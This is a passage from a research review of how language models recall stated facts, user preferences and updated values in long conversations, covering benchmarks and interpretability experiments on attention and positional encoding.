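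The questions cover five abilities: extracting a fact from the history, combining facts from several chats, reasoning about time, using the latest value of something that changed, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information. Only the first is relevant here. Each of its questions concerns a single chat, and the model must recall something the user said, recall something the assistant said, or make a recommendation that reflects a preference the user expressed.

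Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on the standard version with the full transcript, as a baseline for their memory system, Zep. The model answered 81.4% of the 70 questions about the user's statements correctly, 94.6% of the 56 about the assistant's, and 20.0% of the 30 about the user's preferences. Zep's makers sell an alternative to sending the full transcript, so they had no incentive to make that method look good, and thirty questions is a small sample. But the model and the kind of transcript were the same for all three question types, and neither the incentive nor the sample size comes close to explaining the gap of about 60 points between the questions about preferences and those about the user's statements.

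The first of these figures is the closest to a baseline for the flight question. GPT-4o missed about one in five facts that a user had stated once, even though the histories were much shorter than ones in which models already found planted sentences almost every time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judging by the progress on MRCR, current models should do considerably better. Even here, the filler is partly artificial, because the designers assembled each history from simulated chats and existing collections. A real user's chats would be more alike, and the wrong dates in them would be more plausible.

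### Using a fact without being asked for it

Suppose a user mentions a flight on the 12th and later asks, "Can you book me a dentist's appointment for next week?" A good assistant would avoid the 12th, even though the request, unlike "Which day is my flight?", doesn't mention the flight. If the model didn't take the date into account, the user would see this as a failure of memory, even if the model would have given the right date when asked.

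*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Siyan Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, which was built to measure this. PrefEval contains 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, on 20 topics. The user states the preference or reveals it indirectly, and after some unrelated conversation makes a request for which an ordinary, sensible answer would probably conflict with the preference. For example, someone who has said that she dislikes flying might ask how to get from London to Rome. The researchers tested ten models, with up to 100,000 tokens between the preference and the request.

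Most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens, which is very short compared with the contexts in the recall tests above. Adding a reminder to consider the user's preferences improved the results substantially. The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so where it helped, the model must have been able to find the preference in the transcript but hadn't taken it into account. I find this the most useful result in the section for ordinary users, because they can write such a reminder themselves.

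Scale AI's MultiChallenge (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar category called inference memory. It also tests whether models keep to instructions, edit documents reliably and avoid contradicting themselves. The best model at first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4% overall. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) is a spoken version with 452 conversations of three to eight turns. In its example of inference memory, a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe.

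The best model in the spoken test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 57.6% of the inference-memory tasks, and GPT-4o Audio Preview passed 23.5% when it replied in text. These pass rates don't measure how often a chatbot ignores a fact such as an allergy in ordinary conversations. Contributors talked to either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it failed, and only conversations with a failure entered the test. This selected difficult cases and put those two models at a disadvantage. Some tasks also depend on background sounds, such as heavy rain that should influence advice on what to wear, and models did worse on these than on spoken facts. A model also had to meet every criterion to pass a task, so a recipe without nuts could still fail for another reason.

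One comparison within the test is less vulnerable to these problems because it is between two settings of the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 19.7% of the inference-memory tasks when it answered immediately and 30.3% when it could reason first. Wu and colleagues had found that disabling retrieval heads did much more harm when a model reasoned in writing than when it gave only an answer, since written reasoning keeps referring back to the input. Reasoning may help with unprompted recall for the same reason. For example, listing what a dentist's appointment must fit around could lead the model to look back for the time of the user's flight.

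## Recalling the latest value after a fact has been updated

Suppose the user now writes that her flight has moved from 12 May to 14 May. Both messages stay in the context and the second plainly updates the first, so the model has all the information it needs. But a search of the context for "flight" now finds two dates. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier values, such as 12 May, make it harder to recall the latest one, and retroactive interference when later values make it harder to recall the first.

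Large models usually recall the latest value correctly after one or two clear updates. They have made far more errors when a value changed dozens of times, and small models have started making errors after far fewer updates.

### Forty-six categories and a stream of updates

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a memory experiment from psychology to language models. Each test had three steps:

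1. The prompt told the model to keep track of up to 46 categories, such as visual art, tools and landforms.
2. A stream of pairs followed, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: moraine". Every category received the same number of values, between 3 and 400, and each new value replaced the one before. The order was random, except that no category came up twice in a row.
3. The prompt asked for the current value of each category. The score was the share that the model got right.

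With 46 categories and 400 values each, the stream contained 18,400 pairs. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(n)

Here n is the number of values per category, and a and b differ from model to model. Under this rule, each doubling of n lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points, so accuracy falls as much between 10 and 20 values as between 100 and 200. Larger models declined more slowly, but all except one of the medium-sized models had fallen to 0% by 400 values.

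More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran another version that kept the length fixed. Every stream had 46 categories with either 125 or 350 values each, and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was right nearly 100% of the time when asked about two categories and less than 5% when asked about all 46.

Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits models independently of the length of the text. The result also shows that the steep decline depends heavily on asking for 46 answers at once. When the model had to report only two, it could still find the latest values, even though each category had at least 125 values in these streams. A question about one flight is closer to this easier version of the test.

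The order of the updates also mattered. When all the values for one category came together, models' accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to near zero. Longer values were harder to recall, and with 20 updates per category, every model scored below 40% when each value was made of ten words strung together.

Telling the models to forget earlier values did little good. When Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" shortly before the final values, accuracy at 100 updates changed by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors now clustered just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting a made-up question about the current values, a made-up answer from the assistant, and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates as a fresh task. With this addition, Gemini 2.0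 Flash did about as well at 150 updates as it had done at 30 to 45 without it. But this method works by making the model discount everything before the break, which would be a problem for a user who still needs some of that information.

### First value against latest value

Chattaraj and Raj compared the two kinds of interference by asking models about both the first and the latest value in the same streams. The streams had 46 categories with up to 300 values each. They tested 54 models, of which 39 completed every level.

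With three values per category, models averaged about 94% accuracy on both first and latest values. Accuracy on first values was still 96.0% with 50 values per category, then fell to 72.9% with 100, 45.5% with 200 and 24.6% with 300. Accuracy on latest values fell much earlier and ended at about 3%.

The researchers also gave each model one overall score per question, the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by an average of 69.5 points. The gap varied so widely that this average is a poor guide to any particular model. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while GPT-5 scored 186.4 and 99.2.

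The layout of the stream may explain part of the gap, since the latest values take more searching to find than the first ones. The first 46 pairs give the first value for each category. The updates then come in random order, so the latest values are scattered. To collect all 46 of them from a long stream, a reader would have to go back through about 200 pairs on average.

The errors differed as well:

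| What the model gave | Share of errors on first values | Share of errors on latest values |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that appears nowhere in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near match | 1.8% | 0.7% |

In the flight example, a model asked for the latest date would mostly answer "12 May" or leave the date out, and would hardly ever answer "16 May" or "21 May".

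More than 97% of all the wrong answers contained no sign of doubt. This figure includes answers that gave no value, and a user would notice the missing value even if the model didn't point it out. Among the answers that gave no value, 8.6% included an explicit refusal when the question was about the latest value, and none did when it was about the first value.

### The comparison with human memory

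People usually show the opposite pattern, according to the studies that Chattaraj and Raj cite. When people learn one set of word pairs and then a second set with the same cues, the second set tends to disrupt memory of the first more than the first disrupts memory of the second. Chattaraj and Raj add that the result depends on the experiment's design, and that long practice with the earlier material can reverse it. They did not test people, so it is unknown how people would do with 299 competing values.

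Wang and Sun draw on a finding that people's recall of the latest value gets worse at first as old values accumulate, but then levels off. The models' accuracy kept falling. Wang and Sun suggest that people can detach an outdated value from its cue before they store the new one, and that models lack a mechanism for this.

Both comparisons leave out that the people had to rely on memory, while the models had the complete list in their input. A person with the list would read up from the bottom to find the latest value and make few mistakes. The experiments show that models are bad at a task that resembles a memory test, which is more surprising, and arguably more worrying, than if they had forgotten the values.

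### The same text without the updates

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, isolated the effect of updates more directly in *When Context Changes*. Their simplest test reassigns a variable several times among unrelated lines and asks for its current value. They made a control for each text by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. The values, their positions and the length of the text stay the same, but the variable in the question now has only one value. In the flight example, this would be like changing "my flight is on 12 May" to "my sister's flight is on 12 May".

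Every model tested answered all the controls correctly. With two old values in the text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91% in texts of 20 lines and 70% in texts of 80 lines. With eight old values, it scored 51% and 38%. Longer texts therefore lowered accuracy, but only when they contained old values. Of this model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values and two were values of other variables.

Larger models could handle more old values before their accuracy dropped. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o answered 7 of 50 questions wrong and Qwen2.5-72B answered 11 wrong. Every wrong answer was an old value.

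The same group studied what happens when the user mentions the old value again, as people often do, for example by writing that she had already booked a taxi for the 12th. The researchers created 1,200 conversations in which a user changes preferences about food, music or learning. In half of them, a later message near the question mentioned the old preference again. Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value 84.8% of the time in those conversations, compared with 14.5% in the other half.

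The wording of those messages caused some of the errors. The user said they were "still thinking about" the old option, which a reasonable person could take as a change of mind. When the researchers reworded the message to say that the old choice was no longer current, the share of answers in which Qwen gave the old value fell from 84.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 19.0% to zero.

To measure the effect of position alone, they kept that clear wording and moved the message. Qwen gave the old value in 14.8% of conversations when the message was far from the question and in 36.7% when it was near. GPT-4o never gave the old value. Mentioning an outdated date can therefore mislead a small model even when the user calls it outdated, but I think ambiguity caused most of the original effect.

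### Multiple choice hides the error

A test's format affects whether it reveals that a model is giving outdated values. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 conversations that test whether models can disregard information that should no longer count. Models did well when there was nothing to disregard, but much worse when some information no longer counted. Better memory in the first case did not make models better at disregarding information in the second.

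The Berkeley group tested Qwen2.5-7B on 783 of these conversations about changing preferences, once with free-form answers and once with multiple choice. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69.3% and 70.9%. But old preferences made up 82.1% of the wrong free-form answers and only 29.4% of the wrong multiple-choice answers. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice results would conclude that old preferences were a minor cause of error.

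GPT-4o classified most of the free answers. In a check of 40 examples, it disagreed with human labels on 4, none of which involved an old value. The gap between the formats is too large for a few mislabelled answers to explain. The results with free answers are more relevant because people who use chatbots ask open questions.

### Which old value comes back

Chattaraj and Raj describe the models' errors as a bias towards the earliest values. *When Context Changes* instead reports that wrong answers tend to be the value just before the current one. If a flight moved from 12 May to 13 May and then to 14 May, a model that got the date wrong would tend to answer "12 May" according to the first paper and "13 May" according to the second.

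The evidence for a bias towards the earliest values is strongest where models made the fewest errors. When each category had three values, models got about 94% of the answers right. Chattaraj and Raj found that the old values in the wrong answers had an average position of 0.12, on a scale from 0 (the start of the stream) to 1 (the end). As the number of values grew, the average moved towards the middle, which is also what picking old values at random would produce.

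*When Context Changes* shows a clearer preference for recent values. When the text contained two old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value instead of the current one 54 times, and each time it gave the more recent of the two. With eight old values, it gave the most recent old value in 43.9% of such errors, compared with the 12.5% expected if it had picked among them at random. GPT-4o made seven errors, all with 64 old values in the text, and each time it gave one of the two most recent old values.

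Wang and Sun's results may reconcile the two accounts. As the number of updates grew, wrong answers shifted from values just before the current one to values much earlier in the stream. At the highest update counts, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, and many of the remaining errors came from the first few updates. Wrong answers may therefore come mostly from recent values when there are few updates and from early values when there are many. This doesn't explain Chattaraj and Raj's result with three values, and they also found a much lower rate of invented values than Wang and Sun's account would suggest. The two teams used different models and different rules for sorting answers, so the conflict remains unresolved.

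For most users the dispute is academic. If the flight has moved only once, there is only one old date to return.

### Whether larger models do better

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, while context window size made no significant difference. Among 30 open models, model size and context window size together explained 26% of the variation in an overall score. Chattaraj and Raj found that model size explained 49% of the variation in recall of first values but 6% for latest values, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that extra capacity protects the first value but doesn't help a model select the latest.

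Chattaraj and Raj's estimates of model size are a weak point. Companies rarely publish how many parameters (individual weights) their models have, so the researchers acknowledge that they had to estimate the number for proprietary models. They list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, and the three versions of GPT-4.1 at 1.76 trillion each, although OpenAI sells the mini and nano versions as smaller models. GPT-5-nano scored 21.0 on latest values against 99.2 for GPT-5, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 73.9 against 118.6 for GPT-4.1. With realistic sizes, both comparisons would probably count as evidence that size helps.

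Many of their models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. Chattaraj and Raj point out that total size then overstates how much of the model is being used. Wang and Sun had limited their analysis to open models, whose sizes are known. Together with the Berkeley results for small and large models, this makes it more likely than not that size also helps models recall the latest value, although it doesn't remove the problem.

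The smallest models can fail to recall the latest value in very short texts. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly changed one attribute of a person, such as a job or a favourite colour, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. Phi-3.5-mini gave the latest value 61.8% of the time after eight values and Mistral-7B 44.0% after 16, while Qwen2.5-7B still gave it 81.0% of the time after 64.

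That last figure is far better than the same model's 51% with eight old values in the Berkeley test. One possible reason is that the updates here came one after another, while the Berkeley texts had unrelated lines between them. Wang and Sun also found that models did better when the updates to one category came together.

### Compressed models

People who run a model on their own computer often use a quantized copy, which saves memory by storing the weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati compared the full and quantized versions of their three models on identical prompts. With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after 64 values fell from 81.0% to 68.3%, and Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini each lost 7 to 8 points at the levels given above. At 8 bits the losses were smaller, and Qwen showed no clear loss.

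Average accuracy across all levels and types of value changed by about three points or less, and Phi's rose slightly, so a general benchmark could easily miss the effect. In the tests with words as values, at least 99.8% of the wrong answers were old values in both the full and compressed versions.

The loss did not appear when the values were numbers, such as temperatures or share prices. If anything, the 4-bit versions did relatively better as the number of updates increased. The researchers suggest that compression blurs the distinction between words of similar meaning but leaves numbers distinct. If they are right, a compressed model might mix up a user's old and new jobs but still recall her flight date as well as the uncompressed model does. All three models were small, and the researchers tested only one compression library, so the results may not hold for larger models or other compression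 methods.

### Whether reasoning helps

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering does not always help models recall the latest value. Wang and Sun compared four models with and without reasoning, and only one did better with it. Chattaraj and Raj found that reasoning models were better than others at recalling first values but did poorly on latest values. OpenAI's o1, for example, ranked first of 39 models on first values and 35th on latest values.

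Practical limits probably account for some of these failures. In Wang and Sun's experiments, reasoning models ran out of output space at around 100 updates or earlier, so Wang and Sun couldn't test them at higher levels. In Chattaraj and Raj's experiments, o1 scored 22.0 on latest values, exactly what a model would score if it got every question right with three values per category and every question wrong with ten or more. But o1 also found every first value in streams with 300 values per category. A model that can do that should be able to pick the last of ten values, so its answers may have been cut off or in the wrong format, which would produce the same score.

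The Berkeley group's tests allowed more room for reasoning and asked for one value at a time. In *When Context Changes*, the conversations with the most updates had 384 exchanges, in which one item, such as a meeting room or a delivery route, had 256 old values before its current one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning, gave the current value in all 36 conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 34.

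GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning mode, was right in 3 of the 36 when it answered directly. Telling it to reason in one sentence first raised this only to 4, and the other 32 answers were old values. One sentence was evidently not enough at this level, although it had helped Qwen2.5-7B with eight or fewer old values. These results are strong evidence that extended reasoning solves the basic problem of repeated replacement, at least when the model has enough room to finish reasoning.

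### Why newer models failed on operation logs

The same researchers also found a task on which newer models did poorly. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. This task was very different from GPT-5's, so the scores don't show that the newer models are worse than GPT-5 at recalling an updated fact.

Each text was a log of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release system. The log began by listing the item in each of 16 slots. Each operation then rotated the items among two, three or four slots, and the model had to ignore operations marked as aborted or as tests. Finally, the model had to say which item was in a particular slot at the end of the log.

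In the conversations with 256 old values, one message states the current value, and the model only has to find it. With the log, the model has to work out the answer from a long series of moves, each of which depends on the ones before, because no line states it. It is as if the user never gave a new date but kept writing that her flight had swapped dates with her dentist's appointment, and then that the appointment had swapped with the conference.

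One mistake anywhere in such a chain usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right has about a 37% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. In one of its failures, Opus 4.8 worked backwards through the log and traced 210 moves in a row correctly, then followed an item to the wrong slot. In nine of its 22 failures, the model reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens before it finished, rather than giving a wrong answer.

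All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, so they fit the definition of an old-value error. We can't infer much about their cause from this, because with only 16 items moving around for 2,048 operations, almost every item will have been in almost every slot at some point. A simple tracking mistake would therefore nearly always produce an old value.

Further checks support this reading. When the researchers supplied the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 questions correctly. On four trial logs, the researchers removed the operations that didn't affect the item in question but kept every relevant move, and GPT-5.6 Sol again gave the right answer every time. Picking out the right line at each step may therefore be harder than following the chain, although four logs are too few to settle that. It is clear enough that finding a stated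 value and reconstructing an unstated one are different abilities.

### From hundreds of updates to one or two

In an ordinary conversation about a trip, the user changes her flight once or twice, says that it has moved, and asks only about that flight. The assistant often repeats the new date back to her. Each of these details should make the latest date easier to recall than a value in a stream of 13,800 pairs, and the closest tests suggest that capable models rarely get it wrong.

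The Berkeley group built 180 sets of updates about things like meeting rooms and delivery points, with either one or four old values, and turned each into four versions of a conversation. GPT-4o answered all 720 questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 697 correctly. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse, and in the versions with more natural wording it gave an old value about a quarter of the time. Newer models had already overtaken GPT-4o by the time of the test, so its perfect score is good news for users of current chatbots. A small model running on a laptop can still make errors after even a single change.

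Another part of *When Context Changes* tested whether models could use updated facts to make a plan. Users or system logs revised the requirements for an event or a schedule, and the model had to choose the best plan. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each gave the best plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were incomplete or in an unusable format, and none was a readable plan based on outdated requirements.

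Some real uses do involve dozens of changes. Wang and Sun give the example of a patient's blood pressure, which staff measure repeatedly during a hospital visit. A shopping list, a household budget or a program's requirements can change just as often over a long conversation. *One Battle After Another* (2025) simulates a user who keeps changing the instructions and topics until repeated failures use up a set amount of patience. GPT-5 did best, but the test measures instruction following rather than recall of facts.

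These experiments can't show how often chatbots give real users outdated facts. The researchers wrote or generated all the conversations, and they made the updates explicit so that every question would have one correct answer. People are often less clear. A user who earlier said she would land on 12 May may later write only "I land on the 14th", and the model then has to detect that the date has changed.

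## Why the old value can win inside the model

A user may tell a model that she has moved her flight from 12 May to 14 May, and the model may still answer "12 May" when asked for the date. It may have lost the new date before answering, or it may have had the new date available when it answered and given the old one anyway. Experiments on small models mostly support the second explanation.

Telling the two apart requires seeing the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, which outside researchers can do only with open models. Most of the evidence comes from the Berkeley group's *When Context Changes*, which examined the internal computations of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The questions were simple, such as which kind of music the user currently prefers. Nobody outside the companies can run the same tests on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so it is unknown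 whether their rarer errors arise in the same way.

### Reading the current value from the hidden state

At every layer, a model represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In the last layer, the hidden state at the answer position determines which token comes next. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from such a list. For each candidate value v, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns the sums into probabilities:

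q_v = exp(w_v · h + b_v) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h + b_u)

Here h is the hidden state, w_v and b_v are the probe's learned weights and constant for v, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates. Researchers use linear probes because they can only pick up information that is already easy to read from the hidden state. A more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

The Berkeley group split its 1,200 conversations about changing preferences into five parts and tested a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The conversations had 21 possible values in total. As a control, the group repeated the procedure with the correct values randomly reassigned among the conversations.

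When the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. With shuffled labels, the average was 3.2% to 6.4%, about the same as guessing among 21 values. Guessing among the seven values of the right kind might be a fairer comparison, since the question names the preference, but that would give only 14%.

The current value was represented somewhat more weakly on old-value errors. After adjusting for conversation length, the probe's probability for the current value was about 7 percentage points lower on those errors than on correct answers. The weakening was much greater in Pythia, the smallest model, where the difference was 32 points.

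A probe's success also proves less than it may seem to, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes six models that tracked a variable through Python programs. When a model got the value wrong, a probe could often recover the right one, but it never outperformed the model's own scores for the possible answers. The right value was often the model's second choice. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a probe could read a running count from the hidden state, but changing the state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer.

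In these same conversations, half the users say they are "still thinking about" the old option, so ambiguity may explain some of the old answers.

### Where the attention goes

If the current value is available, the next place to look is attention. For each attention head at the answer position, the Berkeley group added up the weight on the old values, A_old, and the weight on the current value, A_current. The old-value share is

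ρ_old = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

If a head gives a weight of 0.3 to "14 May" and 0.1 to the old value, "12 May", its old-value share is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. The remaining 0.6 of the weight doesn't affect this share.

In Qwen, the average share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly, with the largest differences in the late layers. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. Llama made the same kind of error about as often as Qwen, so average attention can't fully explain the errors in both models. A few attention heads could still cause Llama's errors without noticeably changing the average across all heads.

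These are correlations and need careful interpretation. In another comparison, the researchers paired conversations containing an update with equally long ones in which nothing conflicted. In five models, the update shifted attention towards the old value even when the model answered correctly, so some competition from the old value is normal.

Choosing the latest value also seems to involve a different mechanism from finding a fact that the user stated once. Of the eight Qwen heads that most favoured the latest assignment, only two were among the top 16 retrieval heads, which copy facts from earlier text. Across all heads, the ranking by preference for the latest assignment was unrelated to the ranking by retrieval.

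### Replacing parts of a failed run

To test for causes, the Berkeley group took parts of the computation from a successful run and inserted them into a failed one. They paired 120 prompts in which Qwen had returned an old value with renamed controls, which Qwen answered correctly. The researchers then measured how far each replacement moved the failed run towards the successful one:

R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

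Here g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. An R of 100 means the replacement restored the whole gap, and a negative R means it made the old value even stronger.

To compute attention scores, the model compares a query from the position it is working on with a key for each token in the context. The researchers could replace either the query or the keys.

| Part replaced in Qwen | Average recovery (R) |
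|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Keys of all the assignments | 11.1 |
| Query at the answer position | 11.2 |

The result for the keys is more informative than the high figure for late hidden states, because by that stage the successful run's answer is largely determined and the replacement copies that answer into the other run. Changing only the old assignments' keys, which attention matches against the question, restored about half the gap, while changing the current assignment's key made performance worse. The old values were matching the question too well. These prompts also contained no remarks about "still thinking", so ambiguity can't account for the result.

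Chattaraj and Raj attribute their results to the way attention protects early material, and had listed removing attention heads as a next step. The Berkeley group did this in Pythia, which has only 144 heads. They used one set of examples to find the heads that promoted old values and a separate set to test the model without them. Removing those heads corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors, while removing equally many random heads from the same layers corrected an average of 8.7%. But removing the heads that favoured the current value caused no more errors than removing random ones.

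Two Pythia attention heads gave less weight to the current value when the model returned an old value than when it answered correctly. One head's average weight fell from 0.75 to 0.40, and the other's fell from 0.57 to 0.08. But what each head would pass on from the current value, if it attended to it, hardly differed between right and wrong answers. When the researchers replaced selected inputs to the second head's keys, they recovered 75% of the gap in answer scores, compared with 6% for random inputs.

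They also tested when the error arises, by cutting Pythia's conversations short and asking the question early. In 39 of 121 failures, the model already favoured the old value straight after the update. In the other 82, it came to favour the old value only as more text followed. Replacing the update's key with the key from a successful run corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately. It corrected 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. The larger models made too few errors in this test for a similar analysis.

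In Qwen and Llama, the researchers could still remove some errors by pushing the final hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with the current value. At the strongest setting, this removed the original error more often than an equally large random push did, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. The same push in a middle layer had almost no effect. This partly answers the objection that the model may be unable to use information that a probe can read. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so the test shows that they could control the output and does not reveal what had gone wrong.

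### How several weaker values can outweigh a stronger one

The Berkeley group explains the competition with a model reduced to one layer of attention. It assumes that the model copies exactly one of the values and that the probability of copying value i is its attention weight:

P(v_i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the attention score of value i, and T is a temperature that sets how strongly differences in score count. With one current value c and one old value o, dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator, which leaves

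P(v_c) / P(v_o) = exp((s_c − s_o) / T)

If the scores are close, the odds are close to even, although nothing has happened to the current value itself.

Suppose T is 1, the current date has a score of 2.0 and a single old date has a score of 1.2. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.2) is 3.32, so the current date gets 7.39 / 10.71, or about 69%. If the flight has moved four times and all four old dates have a score of 1.2, the denominator grows to 7.39 + 4 × 3.32 = 20.67, and the current date gets about 36%. It still has the highest score, but the old dates together get 64%. To get back to 69%, the current date would need a score of about 3.4.

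More generally, k old values, each with score s_o, together outweigh the current one when k exceeds exp((s_c − s_o) / T), which is 2.2 in this example. Adding a conference on 16 May would reduce the weight on every flight date but leave their relative odds unchanged. This fits the finding that models had little trouble with long texts that contained no old values.

This account doesn't fully explain the errors, however, because in most of the Berkeley experiments the models always gave their top-scoring answer instead of drawing one at random. Under that rule, the one-layer model would answer correctly even against four old dates, since the current date gets 36% and each old one gets 16%. An error would then occur only if later layers pool the influence of the old values or if one old value outscores the current one. The second happened in Pythia, where on failures the strongest old value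 outscored the current one by an average of 0.26 in one of the two heads described above and by 6.31 in the other.

The account also does not predict individual answers. The researchers tried to predict them with a linear rule that combined how recent a value was with how well it matched the variable in the question. The rule was right for 43.0% of Qwen's answers, while the match alone was right for 79.2%. The one-layer model is best understood as a proof that a model can keep a value and still fail to select it.

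### Why later text does not automatically score higher

It would help if attention always gave later statements a higher score. Many language models, including Qwen and Llama, mark order with rotary position encoding, which does not guarantee this. The method divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the distance d between them affects the result. For keys with the same content, the score is

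s(d) = Σ_b w_b cos(d θ_b + ψ_b)

where each pair b has its own strength w_b, speed of rotation θ_b and starting angle ψ_b. A cosine rises and falls, so a greater distance can mean a higher score.

*When Context Changes* gives an example with a single pair that completes a full turn every ten tokens, with a strength of 1 and a starting angle of 0. If the current value is one token away and the old one is five tokens away, their scores are 0.81 and −1, so the current value is favoured by about six to one. If five more tokens follow, the two statements stay in the same order, but their distances become six and ten, their scores become −0.81 and 1, and the old value is favoured by the same margin.

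Real models combine many pairs that turn at different speeds, which makes such neat reversals less likely. But the slow pairs turn so little from one token to the next that they barely separate neighbouring positions, as *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) explains. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the context grows, rotary attention becomes no more likely to favour a near position than a much more distant one. Developers often slow the rotations to handle longer texts. According to Du and colleagues, this helps a model tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart.

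Measurements of trained models support this. Chen, Lv and colleagues found in *HoPE* that attention declined with distance only over short ranges. Across the whole context it was U-shaped, which would favor a date given at the start of a conversation as well as one given at the end.

The proofs show only that rotary encoding alone can't make a model track order reliably. Models can still learn order, because they can use wording such as "has moved to" and their later layers can combine information from many heads. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score at picking out one of several identical requests in half a million tokens, which would be impossible without tracking order reliably, whatever encoding it uses.

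### The earlier statement stays in place

Research on entity tracking, which means following objects as they change place or owner, suggests that language models leave earlier statements as they are and work out the effect of the changes when the question arrives. A person who hears that a flight has moved might instead cross out the old date and write in the new one right away.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. If a model kept an up-to-date record, a probe at the end of the text should be able to read the contents of every box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of any mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, while probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right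 almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. The models gathered the relevant pieces in parallel at the last token instead of working through the changes one by one from layer to layer.

The models handled removal crudely, by attaching a tag to the removed object's name that made them less likely to mention the object for any box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new errors. In one test, a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When the researchers erased the tag in these failed cases, the hat reappeared in 66% of CodeLlama's answers and 59% of Llama's. They could also read a tag at the name of the box, but erasing it had no effect, which makes it another case where the models did not use readable information.

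If dates work the same way, telling a model that a dentist's appointment on 12 May is cancelled could make it less likely to give 12 May as the date of a flight. This is a guess based on experiments with hats and boxes, but it would be easy to test.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies a single swap. Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, the boxes exchange contents, and the model is asked what Box R contains. When the question came, one group of attention heads redirected the search from Box R to Box S, and another group then retrieved "sock" from the original sentence about Box S. The models had not rewritten the pairings of box and object after the swap. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

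When Oh and Demberg changed only where the redirecting heads attended, the model's preference shifted strongly to the object at the new location. This is causal evidence that these heads act as a pointer. In Gemma, the pointer depended on a match between queries and keys, while in Llama the keys carried most of the information.

A swap differs from a change of flight date because the model still needs both original statements to find the answer. Even so, both studies help explain why a model might choose an outdated value. The old statement is still there in full, and the model must choose again for each question. This gets harder when there are more changes to combine. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, models that answered immediately began to fail at three swaps, although they could still report the last swap. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on long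 operation logs look similar, but those models reasoned at length first, so a slip in the written reasoning could also explain their wrong answers.

### Redirecting attention to the current value

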